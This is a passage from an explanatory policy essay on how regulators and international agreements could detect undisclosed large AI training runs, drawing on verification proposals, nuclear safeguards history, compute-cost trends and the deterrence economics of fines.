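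*Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls its six layers of verification "largely independent", which is fair in the sense that an engineer can still report a violation after someone forges a chip's log. But the three technical layers all require a known site, and the three human layers all tend to weaken when few people know about the violation. If each layer had a 30% chance of exposing a violation and all six were independent, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 88%. At an unknown site, only the human layers would work, and the chance would fall to 66%. If those three layers also succeeded or failed together, it would be only 30%.

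Baker and colleagues designed the scheme for agreements between states and did not estimate its overall probability of catching an evader. They think states could eventually become confident in it, but expect that evaders could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. The human layers could provide some assurance sooner. AI regulators do not appear to have any of the technical layers now, so their chance of discovering a run by an unknown developer depends heavily on someone disclosing it.

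Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding the chips already outside the system. They expect finding hidden chips to become impractical first as the compute threshold falls. Inspectors would then check only the chips that owners chose to show them. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten do not recommend focusing research on finding hidden chips, because progress may be easier on the other two.

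The compute threshold greatly affects how hard it is to find an undisclosed training run. In one review of eight international proposals, four would ban training above a certain size, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A 145-day run would take about 200 H100s at the lowest limit and about 200,000 at the highest.

Experts also disagree about whether the most ambitious technical methods will work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that optimists expected verification built into chips to take two years and tens of millions of dollars to become reliable enough for use between states, while pessimists thought it impossible.

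The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the most specific estimate of how much computing power a country could secretly acquire. In its Plan A scenario, the United States and China regulate AI jointly and track nearly all the world's AI chips. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that China, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group gives this as an 80% range and assumes that both governments are competent. It says it is substantially uncertain, and its members had different intuitions about secret projects.

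Even a small percentage of the world's AI chips can be enough for a large training run. If the world now has about 50 million H100-equivalents, 0.1% is 50,000, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. A system that accounted for 99.9% of the world's AI chips could therefore still miss a run ten times the size of the EU's threshold.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write Plan A, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group expects a secret project with 1.5% of the chips to need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. This is not an estimate of how long the project would stay hidden, and no published estimate of that appears to exist.

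### What nuclear inspectors missed

Nuclear safeguards provide a longer record. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has traditionally planned its inspections of the most sensitive declared material to have a 90% chance of noticing if enough for one bomb went missing. It has no comparable figure for undeclared sites, several of which went unreported for years.

| Undeclared activity | Began | Exposed | What revealed it |
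|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | Early 1980s | 1991 | A defector, and inspections after the Gulf War |
| North Korea's extra plutonium production | About 1989 | 1992 | IAEA analysis of samples from a declared site |
| Iran's Natanz enrichment plant | About 2000 | 2002 | An exiled opposition group |
| Libya's enrichment programme | Mid-1990s | 2003 | Intelligence on its suppliers, a seized shipment and Libya's own admission |
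| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | Israeli intelligence |
| Iran's Fordow enrichment plant | About 2006 | 2009 | Western intelligence |

The IAEA's own measurements provided the breakthrough only in the North Korean case. North Korea had declared a small amount of plutonium, and the samples showed that it had produced plutonium more often than it admitted. The inspectors had a site to visit and a declaration to check, as an AI regulator does when a developer understates its compute. The other cases came to light mainly through people and intelligence agencies. In Iraq, some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, which inspectors regularly visited to check declared material.

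Natanz also raised a legal question that AI regulators will recognise. Under the rules that applied to Iran at the time, it did not have to declare a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Building a large secret plant was therefore not necessarily a violation, though Iran had broken its obligations in other ways.

The table understates how long secret programmes can last, because it leaves out any that nobody has discovered. Even so, most of these activities went on for two years or more before they became public, long enough for the start-up to complete several training runs. Nuclear work also leaves physical evidence, such as particles of enriched uranium that inspectors can find years later, whereas a developer that deletes its logs leaves nothing comparable in the building.

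On the other hand, most of these governments controlled their own borders and courts and could threaten anyone who talked. A company in France or California can't stop an engineer from leaving and contacting the authorities, and its government can demand its records. Regulators have these advantages when they enforce domestic AI laws, but may not have them under an agreement between rival states.

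*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models the future of nuclear detection as a race between technologies that help build weapons and those that help find them. It measures success by R, the expected number of secret attempts in ten years that nobody detects. If attempts occur independently, then:

chance of at least one undetected attempt = 1 − e^(−R)

If R, the expected number of undetected violations, is 0.4, the chance of at least one is about 33%. An AI regulator could use the same measure, because a high detection rate may not be enough if many developers try to evade the law. If 20 developers hid a run over ten years and the regulator caught 90% of them on average, R would be 2, and the chance of missing at least one would be about 86%.

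### Falling compute and growing clusters

Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. If the requirement fell to a third each year, a model that now takes 20,000 chips for 145 days would need only about 2,200 chips for the same period two years later. The larger cluster stands out in satellite images, but the public classifier would miss the smaller one. Lawmakers could lower the threshold to keep covering the same capability, but regulators would then have far more companies to watch. Developers can also spread training over several smaller sites. However, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) judges that, under a strict international agreement, a combination of methods would make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret.

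*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, models how falling costs affect enforcement. Each actor compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find it worthwhile, and the authorities may eventually be unable to keep monitoring them all. Suppose a regulator can examine 100 companies closely each year. If 200 companies can afford a run above the threshold, each has a 50% chance of being examined. If the number rises to 2,000, the chance falls to 5% without any change in the law or the regulator's methods.

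Sytsma concludes that export controls and cloud access rules give authorities a limited amount of time, which they can extend by investing in enforcement whose cost rises slowly as the number of actors grows. Automatic checks by cloud companies fit that description better than on-site inspections, since every new site needs another visit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers would notify an authority before training a highly capable model, and compute providers would verify the notice before giving them access to large clusters. A start-up that rented its chips would then have trouble beginning an undeclared run, but a developer with its own chips would not need a provider's permission.

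The most advanced models may become easier to monitor, because companies still build ever larger clusters for them. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had cost $18 billion and used 691 megawatts, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A project on that scale involves too many builders, suppliers and officials to keep the site itself secret. The public map of AI data centres has also expanded quickly, and researchers can now recognise training from a few seconds of a chip's electric current.

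But a company that has just crossed 10^25 FLOP doesn't need a cluster of that size, and better sensors help only at sites the regulator already knows about. A developer near a fixed threshold therefore probably has a growing chance of escaping detection.

### Whether the risk deters anyone

A regulator doesn't need to catch every evader if the risk persuades most developers to comply. The usual economic model of deterrence compares what a developer gains by hiding a run with the penalty it can expect:

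expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of proving the violation × fine

Suppose the start-up would save €2 million by avoiding the paperwork and safety duties that follow a notice. With a 66% chance of detection, a 50% chance of proof and the EU's maximum fine of €15 million for a company its size, the expected penalty is about €5 million, which is more than the start-up would save by hiding the run. If the chance of detection is only 20%, the expected penalty falls to €1.5 million, which is less than the saving. An actual fine might also be well below the maximum.

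The table compares current penalties with the rent for a run of 10^26 FLOP, about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour.

| Penalty | Amount | Compared with the run |
|---|---|---|
| EU maximum, company with turnover below €500 million | €15 million | A little over a tenth |
| EU maximum, company with turnover of €10 billion | €300 million | More than twice as much |
| New York, one year without filing (from 2027) | $365,000 | About 0.3% |
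| California maximum, one violation | $1 million | About 0.7% |

To deter evasion, a fine has to outweigh the benefit of staying silent. It can be smaller than the cost of the run, because an honest developer pays for the chips too. New York's daily penalty could deter evasion only if filing cost the developer very little, and California does not penalize an unannounced run in itself. Large companies have other reasons to comply, such as the risk of losing access to the European market or being prosecuted for lying to officials.

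Raising fines is the simplest way to increase the expected penalty, but it can also keep developers from taking part. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* models developers that choose both whether to join a system of rules and whether to obey it. In its model, larger fines discourage cheating but may also discourage participation, while better detection discourages cheating without driving developers away. Reducing wrongful penalties encourages both participation and compliance. The effect on participation matters most for voluntary schemes such as the White House accord, which a company can decline to join. It matters less for a company in New York, but a foreign developer can still avoid most of the EU's rules by not selling in the EU.

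The model assumes that developers know the rules and weigh the odds of being caught. A larger fine won't deter a company that has never heard of the threshold. A letter to every company that rents or owns enough chips to cross it would reach many such developers, and would make it harder for the others to claim later that they made an honest mistake.
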